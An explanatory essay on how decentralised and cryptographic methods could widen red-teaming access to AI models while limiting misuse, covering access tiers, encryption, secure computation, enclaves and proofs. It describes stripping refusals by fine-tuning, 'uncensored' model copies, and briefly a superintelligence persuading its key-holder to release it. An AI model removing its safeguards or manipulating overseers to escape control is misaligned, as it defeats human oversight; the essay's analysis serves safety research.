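# Decentralised and cryptographically protected AI: wider red-teaming access against the risk of misuse

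## What wider access to an AI model means

Decentralised AI is trained and run on computers that belong to many separate parties, with no single company in charge. Cryptographically protected AI uses encryption and related mathematics to keep a model, or the data that goes into it, secret while people work with it. Both affect who gets access to powerful AI models. If more people have access to a model, more people can look for its faults, and the public depends less on one company's word that it is safe. But more people can also misuse it, and under some arrangements nobody can revoke their access.

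An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, so disputes about access are often about weights. Inference is running a trained model to get an output, as happens on a company's servers when someone asks a chatbot a question. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to make a model decline dangerous requests, but someone else with the weights can use it to make the model comply.

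Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm, so that its developers can fix the faults. In *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*, Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, summarises a red-teaming procedure from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Once developers have trained a first version of a system, a red team gets access to it in a simulated environment and tries to construct a believable situation in which it would fail disastrously. If the team succeeds, the developers feed the transcript back into training, and the cycle repeats until the team finds no more catastrophic failures. That result is some evidence that the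 system is safe, but its strength depends on the team's skill and how much access it had.

### The levels of access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) calls the choice between open and closed models a false dichotomy. It draws on Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes a range of options between a model that outsiders cannot access and one whose every component is public. Five of these options matter most here.

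| Level | Who can test the model | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Any user, by typing | The developer | The developer |
| Programming interface | Any customer, with automated tests | The developer; customers too, where it offers fine-tuning | The developer |
| Deeper access for chosen researchers | Testers whom the developer picks | The developer; testers, on a copy it controls | The developer |
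| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody |
| Full release of data and code | Anyone, including the way it was made | Anyone, including by training it afresh | Nobody |

A chat product gives people little more than a text box. Many users will find faults by accident, and some will look for them, but a chat product is poorly suited to serious testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The safeguards around a commercial product can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and limits on the number of requests can keep a tester from collecting enough answers to support a statistical conclusion.

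An application programming interface, or API, lets customers' own software send requests to the model. Testers can automate their questions, and they sometimes learn more than the developer published. Solaiman mentions, for example, that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API. The developer can see who asks what, limit the rate of requests and close accounts. Some developers also offer fine-tuning through an API. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers, where the weights remain.

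Researchers in AI governance use the term "structured access" for this kind of controlled use, in which the developer limits who may do what with a model instead of releasing its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Shevlane and attributes its appeal to the developer's power to enforce a policy, monitor use and revoke permission. Critics of the large companies dislike that same power because it lets the developer decide who gets access. The paper proposes sorting users into tiers by purpose and having regulators administer the tiers instead of companies.

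Some researchers get more access to a model than customers do. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the weights, and read and change the model's internal values as it runs. Charnock and colleagues add a grey-box level in between, where a tester might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on data they choose. Even a black-box tester may get something the public doesn't, such as a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to decline harmful requests.

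Wider access does not require the developer to hand over the model file, since testers can work through an interface to the developer's servers or on its premises. The developer also decides how long testers have, and the time is often short. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

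Once a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer no longer controls access to it. People can copy the model, study it, fine-tune it and pass it on without telling anyone. Hardware still keeps some of them out, as Solaiman noted that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run the large models. But for any given level of ability, this barrier doesn't last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI within a year or less. Licences, such as the one Meta attaches to its Llama models, also set conditions on use, but they only restrain people who intend to obey them.

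If an open-weight model is withdrawn, hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, but copies on private disks remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such deletion as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A developer who fixes a fault in an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the fix, whereas the operator of a closed model can roll it out to every user. Users also routinely remove safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face.

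Full release adds the training data and the code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for weights that come with data and code, so that others can replicate the work, though journalists and companies often apply it to any downloadable model. Its examples are research projects such as OLMo and Marin, while Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek count only as open weights. Fully open releases are rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

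Publishing a model's training data along with its weights helps testers considerably, because they can check whether dangerous material went into the model instead of guessing from its outputs. It probably helps malicious users less, because they can already run the model with the weights alone. Seger and colleagues make the general point that the benefits and risks depend on exactly which components a developer publishes.

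### Why a good test is also a hazard

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. If the model refuses to answer, it may have no useful knowledge of the subject, or it may have a good deal of knowledge that fine-tuning has trained it to withhold. In the second case, a malicious user who got round the refusal could obtain that knowledge. To get answers from the model, the tester needs the developer to supply a helpful-only version or allow the tester to fine-tune the refusals away.

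If a model answers a red-teamer's questions about hazardous biology well, the tester ends up with a transcript of dangerous information, a way to get more of it, and perhaps a method for defeating the finished product's safeguards, any of which would be useful to a malicious user. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can fine-tune a model and probe its filters could misuse or accidentally disclose what they learn about harmful capabilities and ways past the safeguards, and that detailed transcripts might include information about specific pathogens.

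They nevertheless think that companies can probably manage it. A company can redact details that aren't essential to a result, restrict the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security, require non-disclosure agreements, issue accounts that expire, and log everything an evaluator does. This seems right for a handful of established organisations, since other industries let auditors see secrets on similar terms. But most of these measures depend on knowing who the tester is and being able to exclude or sue that person afterwards. They would be hard to apply to ten thousand volunteers and impossible to apply to a stranger with a downloaded copy. Simply widening access is therefore difficult, because each new group of testers brings a new perspective but is harder to vet than the previous one.

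A tester needs to know only whether a model can give dangerous help, while a malicious user needs the help itself. This difference leaves some room for hope, and cryptographic methods are of interest here largely because some of them might give testers their answer without revealing the dangerous help.

### Where the question arose

People in computer security have long faced a similar problem, since an accurate report of a software flaw also shows how to exploit it. In April 2023 Duettmann published a five-part series on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI safety, arguing that the AI safety field was neglecting what security and cryptography could offer. The posts survey other people's ideas more than they propose a plan.

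The ideas included markets run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Individuals would earn money by contributing data to a model, and developers would pay to use it. Duettmann saw some merit in such designs because participants check on one another, and a varied system is less exposed to a single point of failure or to one AI system seizing control. But given the risks of unchecked open-sourcing, Duettmann thought it unclear whether highly decentralised systems would make AI safer, and worried that a system on a ledger nobody can alter might develop in ways that nobody could stop. One commenter suggested a compromise in which the ledger would track rights and royalties while training stayed centralised. That would pay contributors fairly and leak less capability.

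Duettmann was more hopeful about red-teaming. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* includes a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that no red team employed during training catches all the flaws that real users find after release. If Altman is right, hiring more testers will not be enough to find them all, and a developer has to draw on the public somehow. Duettmann suggested paying bounties to users who report severe flaws privately to the company. This depends on the reports staying private and on the company still being able to repair the model.

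The next month, Duettmann wrote an opinion essay for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, *How Crypto Can Help Secure AI* (25 May 2023). It asked whether skills from the crypto community could help make AI safe, and expressed the hope that security communities would help with red-teaming. This is consistent with the earlier doubt, because one can want help from people who are good at breaking systems without wanting to run AI on the systems they build.

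In July 2023, about sixty researchers, engineers and funders, including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, met at the Internet Archive in San Francisco to work on such questions. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) describes working groups on hidden backdoors in models, hardware security and collusion between AI systems, and announces a grant programme for security and cryptography techniques in AI safety.

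### How far open models trail closed ones

As of December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model on a common index. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, which a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on its own general index. In October, Barry reported a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where misuse is a particular worry, in *Open-weight AI models are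 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions, possibly because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models could be further behind the true frontier. If the lag between released models stays within this range, anyone with the hardware will be able to run a model as capable as December 2026's best closed model by about the autumn of 2027.

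## Cryptographic tools for computing on secrets and proving results

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer has to decrypt the data before working on it. Some newer tools let a computer work on data it cannot read, and others let it prove that it did the work correctly. A tester could use both kinds to check whether a model is dangerous without taking possession of it. The tools differ a good deal in what they hide and in whom the user still has to trust.

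| Tool | What it hides | From whom | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | A prompt and its answer | The server that does the computing | The mathematics and the key-holder |
| Secure multi-party computation | Inputs, and the weights if wanted | Each of the computing parties | That the parties do not pool their shares |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Each participant's data and updates | The coordinator and the other participants | That the coordinator does not invent participants |
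| Differential privacy | Whether one person's record was in the data | Anyone who sees the result | Whoever adds the noise |
| Secure enclave with attestation | Data, and the weights if wanted | The machine's owner | The chip maker, the code and the building |
| Commitment | A value, until its owner reveals it | Everyone | The mathematics |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except that a statement is true | The person checking it | The mathematics, and that the statement is the relevant one |

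### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. RSA, an encryption scheme from the 1970s, has this property for multiplication. Suppose a user encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, and 3 becomes 27. A server that sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 18. That is also the encryption of 6, so the user decrypts 18 and gets 6. The server has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number. Anyone could break this small example by trying all 33 possibilities, but real keys are hundreds of digits long. Fully homomorphic schemes allow addition as well as multiplication, and programmers can build or approximate any other calculation from those two.

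*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes how current systems apply this to AI. The user encrypts a prompt and sends it to the company's server. The server runs the whole model on the encrypted prompt, so the company never sees the original text, and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. The model's weights stay unencrypted on the server, where the user can't see them.

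Fully homomorphic encryption is slow for two main reasons. The scheme can only add and multiply, so programmers must replace every other function in the model with a polynomial that approximates it. Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server has to run a slow clean-up step, called bootstrapping, before the noise corrupts the result. *Cerium* (2025) reports 5,890 bootstraps for one pass of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, over a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). The pass took 370 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), which is about 12,000 times as long as the 0.03 seconds it took without encryption.

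Running a model under encryption is getting faster. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. When You and colleagues ran *Cerium*'s version of the model on one H100, their system was no faster than *Cerium*'s, so most of the single-GPU gain seems to come from a better way of writing the model in encrypted arithmetic. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that outsiders can study, which runs all 32 layers of the model on a single H100.

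Those times cover only reading the prompt. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU. *ROSETTA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 6.8 minutes, depending on the model and the length of the text. At 1.61 minutes per token, a 200-token paragraph would take more than five hours. Homomorphic encryption might therefore suit a test that needs only a score or a yes-or-no answer from a small model, but it is still too slow for a conversation, especially with a model as large as today's best.

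### Trask's encrypted network

Current systems encrypt the prompt and leave the model readable. Andrew Trask, founder of the privacy software community OpenMined, proposed the reverse in a 2017 tutorial, *Building Safe A.I.* The owner encrypts the whole network, keeps the key, and can then train and run the network on other people's computers. Trask expected that a thief who copied the network would be unable to use it, and that the network would be unable to affect the outside world until a human decrypted its output.

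The protection from theft is sound in principle, because a thief would get a file of random-looking numbers, and running it would only produce more of them. Trask's own demonstration was weaker. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* identifies his tutorial's scheme as Efficient Integer Vector Homomorphic Encryption, and cryptographers have published attacks on it, including one that recovers the key. A modern scheme would fix this, but storage would be a problem. Even unencrypted weights take up far more space than usual once encoded for homomorphic arithmetic. For Llama-3-8B they filled 112 terabytes, which *Cerium* cut to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in the encoded numbers. Encrypted weights would have no such patterns, so this method would not shrink them.

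Encryption also doesn't stop a customer from collecting thousands of decrypted answers and training an imitation on them. Keeping the model secret now depends on protecting the key, which is far smaller than the model and easier to lock away. But somebody who steals both the key and the encrypted file has the whole model.

Human control over outputs is the less convincing benefit. Encryption prevents anyone but the key-holder from reading the network's outputs, but they are of no use until decrypted, and encryption offers no protection after that. In the LessWrong discussion of *Building Safe A.I*, one reply objected that a superintelligence could probably persuade the key-holder to let it out. Less capable networks pose a risk too, since a key-holder might decrypt a program the network wrote, miss a flaw in it and run it. An automatic filter can't screen outputs before decryption unless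 it also runs under encryption, which requires more computation.

The scheme stops anyone without the key from misusing the network, but it doesn't stop the key-holder from asking for help with a weapon. Unlike with a published model, an owner who destroys every copy of the key makes every copy of the network useless. Whether this counts as human control depends on who holds the key, and it would be safer if no single person held all of it. The standard cryptographic way to arrange that is to split the key into shares.

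### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The usual version for AI splits each secret into shares held by two servers. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The owner picks 45 at random for the first server and gives 63 to the second. The shares add up to 108, which leaves a remainder of 7. A share of 45 is compatible with every secret from 0 to 100, because each secret has exactly one matching second share, so neither server learns anything about the secret from its own share.

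The servers can still calculate with their shares. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a public weight of 3. The first server computes 3 × 45 = 135, which leaves 34 after subtracting 101, and the second computes 3 × 63 = 189, which leaves 88. The user adds the two results to get 122, which leaves 21, or 3 times the input of 7. To add secret numbers, each server adds its own shares of them. Because neural networks consist largely of sums of inputs multiplied by weights, the two servers can do much of the computation without exchanging messages.

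It becomes harder if the weight has to stay secret too. Each server then holds a share of the 7 and a share of the 3, and the product includes terms that combine one server's share with the other's. A technique that Donald Beaver published in 1991 solves this with three numbers prepared in advance, here 5, 8 and their product 40. A dealer, which can be a third party or another protocol, picks the 5 and the 8 at random and splits all three numbers into shares, so that neither server knows any of them. The servers then combine just enough to publish two differences:

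7 − 5 = 2 and 3 − 8 = −5.

These give nothing away, because 5 and 8 were random. But 7 is 5 + 2, and 3 is 8 − 5, so

7 × 3 = (5 + 2)(8 − 5) = 40 + 2·8 + (−5)·5 + 2·(−5) = 40 + 16 − 25 − 10 = 21.

The secret numbers left in this formula are 40, 8 and 5. Each is either added as it is or multiplied by a public number, and a server can do both with its own share. Suppose the first server holds 90, 30 and 60 as its shares of 40, 8 and 5, and the second holds 51, 79 and 46. The first computes 90 + 2·30 − 5·60 and adds the public product, −10, to get −160, which is 42 modulo 101. The second computes 51 + 2·79 − 5·46 = −21, which is 80 modulo 101. The two results add up to 122, which is again 21 modulo 101.

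The servers must never reuse a triple. If they subtracted the same 5 from both 7 and 12, they would publish 2 and 7, and anyone could see that the secrets differ by 5. A large model therefore needs an enormous supply of fresh random material. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds with two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, one for each party. Beforehand, the system took 6.6 seconds to generate about 160 gigabytes of keys, which it could use only once. Most of these keys are for steps other than addition and multiplication, such as comparing two hidden numbers.

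This is much faster than homomorphic encryption, though the prompt was only half as long. Ma and colleagues also treated the weights as public and hid only the user's data. Hiding the weights would add work. They ran both parties in the same laboratory. For BERT-base, a small older language model, they measured 1.1 seconds but projected 9.9 seconds over a long-distance network.

The distance between the servers matters because secrecy depends entirely on them not colluding. If they pool their shares, they can read everything without leaving a trace. Huang and colleagues point out that a promise not to collude is hard to guarantee when both machines are in the same place and perhaps belong to one provider. The promise would be more credible if a developer ran one server and a regulator or university ran the other, but every exchange between them would then have to cross a slower connection.

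### Federated learning and differential privacy

Both of these tools protect the data that goes into a model. In a later lecture, *Privacy Preserving AI*, Trask asks whether one can answer questions using data that one cannot see. In federated learning, a coordinator sends a copy of the model to each place that holds data, such as a hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records, which stay where they are, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the improved model.

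The changes can also reveal something about the records, so secure aggregation hides each hospital's change. Suppose three hospitals want to report changes of 4, 9 and 2, again modulo 101. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number that one of them adds and the other subtracts: 30 for the first and second, 12 for the first and third, and 50 for the second and third. The first hospital sends 4 + 30 + 12 = 46. The second sends 9 − 30 + 50 = 29, and the third sends 2 − 12 − 50 = −60, which is 41 modulo 101. The coordinator adds these to get 116, which is 15 modulo 101, the correct total. It cannot tell what each hospital contributed. But if the coordinator had secretly posed as two of the three hospitals, it could subtract its own numbers and learn the third hospital's change.

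The extra computation is small, and most of the overhead comes from sending updates back and forth in every round. Security also suffers, because a coordinator who cannot see individual updates cannot easily spot a participant who sends a harmful one. In its usual form, federated learning gives every participant a working copy of the model, so it lets participants learn from each other's data without sharing that data, but it does not protect against the spread of the weights.

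Even if nobody sees the training data, the finished model may repeat some of it. *Private Image Analysis with MPC* (2017) makes this distinction. Training under multi-party computation can keep everyone from seeing the data and even the resulting weights, but limiting what the model's predictions leak takes another technique, differential privacy. This means adding random noise, in a measured amount, so that a result hardly depends on any one person's record. In symbols, take any two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single record. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set of possible results S,

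P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including somebody's record can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise, which reduces accuracy, most of all for rare cases, because they resemble single records. The protection also weakens as people ask more questions of the same data, because the ε values for each question add up.

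Differential privacy is designed to protect individuals, such as patients, whose data is used in training, while still letting a model learn general knowledge. It therefore offers little protection against misuse, because a model can still learn a method for making a toxin if that method appears in hundreds of training documents.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read. The processor encrypts the enclave's data in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the calculation runs on unencrypted data at nearly normal speed.

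Attestation lets a remote user check which program an enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the loaded code and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code they expected, and only then sends their data or the key to an encrypted model. Somebody still has to read the code to judge whether the program is any good.

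Enclaves slow inference far less than purely mathematical methods such as homomorphic encryption, which slows it by a factor of thousands. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) combined an Intel SGX2 enclave with ordinary GPUs and measured 29% extra time for Llama2-7B and 38% for Llama3-8B. *SecureInfer* (2025), which also divides the work between an Intel enclave and a GPU, took about twice as long as a GPU alone and produced 8.44 tokens a second.

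The weak point of enclaves is the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on them, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine and fairly cheap equipment, so a remote hacker could not carry them out, but the machine's owner, a technician or anyone who got into the server room could. The attacks did the most damage to trust in attestation. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can issue valid-looking attestations for code that is not running in an enclave, and a remote user has no way to notice.

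Manufacturers generally reply that they never promised protection against such attackers. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the technology consultancy noze, notes that the declared security perimeter of the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable in a guarded data centre whose operator has a reputation to lose. It is a serious gap if the computer belongs to an anonymous stranger, because the person the enclave is supposed to keep out then has physical access to it.

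### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Some guarantees do not depend on any chip. The simplest is a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. A developer feeds a model's weights, together with a random number, into a function that produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from it to the weights, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it. When the developer reveals the weights or proves something about them, everyone can check that they are the original ones. A plain fingerprint is quick to compute, but one that supports the proofs described next takes longer.

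A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For AI, the statement might be that the weights with a given fingerprint produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. An honest prover must always be able to convince the checker, a dishonest one must have only a negligible chance of doing so, and the checker must learn nothing about the weights beyond what the statement says.

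Random tests let anybody check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Suppose a server claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The checker picks a random list of numbers, multiplies it by the first table and then the second, and separately multiplies the same list by the server's claimed product. This takes far less work than multiplying the tables, and the two results agree if the claim is correct. If even one entry is wrong and the arithmetic is done modulo 101, the results still agree with a chance of at most 1 in 101. Real systems use moduli so large that this never happens in practice. Proof systems turn every step of a model into equations that they can test in a similar way, and they mask the numbers involved so that the test does not disclose them.

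Making a proof takes much longer than checking it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, for Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. Published proving times for zkLLM vary enormously with the set-up. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, which is unnecessary when the text already exists. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 33.6 seconds to prove 1,024 tokens at once for a 7-billion-weight model, which was still 341 times as long as running the model.

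Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, on a GPU with 3.5 times as many cores as Nvidia's older A100. This works out at roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens. It isn't zero-knowledge yet, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, which *Sable* uses for comparison, does hide the weights and reaches a similar rate on an H100, counting only the weights the model uses for each token. The company Attestable announced 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, which would make proofs nearly as fast as conversation. But noze found that, as of August 2026, the company had not said which proof system it used. This is a basic omission, because the purpose of a proof is to remove the need to trust the prover.

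Most of these systems prove single answers, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how a model scores on a test. The auditor first says what kind of score to compute. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. For a 13-billion-weight model and a text of 512 tokens, the proof would take 131 seconds on an A100, and checking it would take less than half a second. The commitment takes more than two minutes for every billion weights, but one commitment serves for all later audits. The 131 seconds is the sum of parts measured separately on made-up data, so a complete proof may be somewhat slower.

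Proving a score is much easier than proving how a developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a network with 10 million weights, and training takes many steps. They also warn that a certificate establishes only one score on one set of questions and does not guarantee more broadly that the model is safe.

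*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that combines proofs with secrecy for the user. A client can have other machines run the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 without showing them the prompt, and can check the result. The client stores 179 megabytes, whereas running the model locally would take 140 gigabytes.

### Deposits and spot checks

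If a full proof costs hundreds of times as much as the work, it may be cheaper to make cheating unprofitable. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, observes that a network which rewards people for their contributions gives them a clear reason to fake the work. To deter this, the network can require a deposit from each worker, redo a random sample of the jobs, and confiscate the deposit of anyone caught cheating.

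How many jobs need checking is a short calculation. Let c be what it costs the worker to do a job, R the reward and S the deposit. An honest worker gains R − c. A cheat spends nothing, and so gains R if nobody checks and loses S if somebody does. With a probability p of being checked, the cheat gains (1 − p)R − pS on average. Honesty pays better when

R − c > (1 − p)R − pS, that is, when p > c / (R + S).

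With c = 8, R = 10 and S = 90, the threshold is 8/100, or 8%. At that rate, an honest worker gains 10 − 8 = 2, and a cheat gains an average of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2. At any higher rate, honest work pays more. If redoing a job also costs 8, checking adds an average of 0.64 per job. Without a deposit, the threshold would be 8/10, so the network would have to redo four jobs in five. A deposit of 790 would lower the threshold to 1%, but fewer people could afford to take part.

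The formula assumes that a check always catches cheating. If checks catch only half of all cheating, the threshold doubles to 16%. Checks must also avoid punishing honest workers, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *DiFR* addresses how to verify answers despite these differences. The formula also assumes that workers care only about the payment. If somebody else pays a worker 100 to slip in a wrong answer, and the answer does its damage before any check takes place, the threshold becomes (8 + 100)/100, or 108%, so even checking every answer would not deter the worker.

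Some methods also check a result with less computation than repeating the whole calculation. In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the server commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation. The checker then picks an output value at random and traces a random path back through the network to the input, verifying each value along it against the true weights. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.4 milliseconds. Checking isolated values would have worked less well, because two models often behave almost identically in their early layers and diverge only later. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge values that would pass for the real model's, but none of their attempts came close to succeeding.

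The method catches a server that substitutes a noticeably different model, but may miss a subtle change. It also discloses some of the weights, so it doesn't suit a secret model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) compromises by making full cryptographic proofs for only a random sample of a model's layers, and its experiments extend to a 70-billion-weight Llama model. Anchuri and colleagues describe another method, which works when two servers run the same calculation and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee compares their work at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a calculation of a million steps, the referee finds the disputed step after about twenty comparisons and needs to redo only that step.

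Deposits can give workers a reason to return correct answers, but they do not keep the model's weights secret. A spot check can find a wrong answer, but a worker who copies the weights and otherwise does the job perfectly leaves no evidence and so keeps the deposit.

### What a blockchain adds

The participants need a way to hold deposits, record commitments and pay workers. If they trust a company to do this, the simplest solution is for it to use an ordinary database. A blockchain is useful when they don't trust any single party. Its shared ledger can keep a dated record of fingerprints that no single party can alter. It can also run small programs, called smart contracts, that release a payment when a valid proof arrives or confiscate a deposit when a check fails.

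A typical public blockchain does not keep data secret. Every participating computer stores the same records so that it can verify them, and anything posted there, including a model's weights, is public and practically permanent. Nor does a blockchain supply the computing power to run a large model. All the computers repeat the same small calculations to agree on the results, so adding more of them does not increase the amount of work done. Systems that describe themselves as AI on a blockchain generally run the model on ordinary GPUs elsewhere and use the ledger only to hold fingerprints, proofs and payments. Checking that the work elsewhere was done honestly requires attestations, proofs or spot checks.

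## What makes AI decentralised, and how far training over the internet has come

Developers use "decentralised" for at least five different arrangements: the computers are in many places, several parties share coordination of them, many people own the finished model or a share of its earnings, many people hold its weights, or nobody can stop the system. A system can fit one of these descriptions while a single company controls everything else.

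For testing and misuse, it matters most who holds a model's weights, and can therefore inspect or alter it, and whether anyone can withdraw it. The location of the computers has little effect on either.

### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes distinguishing two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates several physically distant pools of computers. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computers, and no central entity coordinates them. People adopt the two for different reasons, but both depend on the same techniques for training over slow connections.

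Large companies distribute their training mainly because it is easier to find enough electricity in several places than in one. The biggest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join data centres in different regions. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-weight model, Nemotron-4, across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Companies that distribute training in this way keep the same control over their models as they would at a single site.

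Decentralised projects aim to pool enough community hardware to build collectively owned models that can rival those of the leading companies. Kryś and colleagues describe two ways such a project can still be centralised. Under algorithmic centralisation, all copies of the model synchronise through one server. Under operational centralisation, an organisation tells each computer what to do and monitors it. A peer-to-peer network would avoid both, with computers that coordinate among themselves, check each other's work, and carry on if some of them fail. As of July 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had fully achieved this.

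### Five systems compared

| System | Where the computers are | Who coordinates | Who owns the result | Who holds the weights | Who can stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Several data centres | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 sites, on different continents | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, which published it | Anyone | Prime Intellect |
| Marin 535B | A cluster at one cloud company | Open Athena | Open Athena, which develops it in public | Open Athena, and anyone after release | Open Athena |
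| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 sites at a time | Covenant AI, through the Bittensor network | Covenant AI, under a licence open to all | Anyone | Covenant AI and, by its account, a founder of Bittensor |
| Federated learning among hospitals | In each hospital | A central server | Whoever the contract names | Every participant | The server's operator |

GPT-4.5 is only distributed. OpenAI trained it in several data centres, but a user or tester would have noticed no difference if OpenAI had used a single data centre.

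INTELLECT-1 is a 10-billion-weight model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on other people's GPUs. Kryś and colleagues use it as their example of decentralised training. But their definition rules out a central coordinator, and Prime Intellect approved every contributor, so the model doesn't strictly meet it. The definition better describes what these projects are aiming for.

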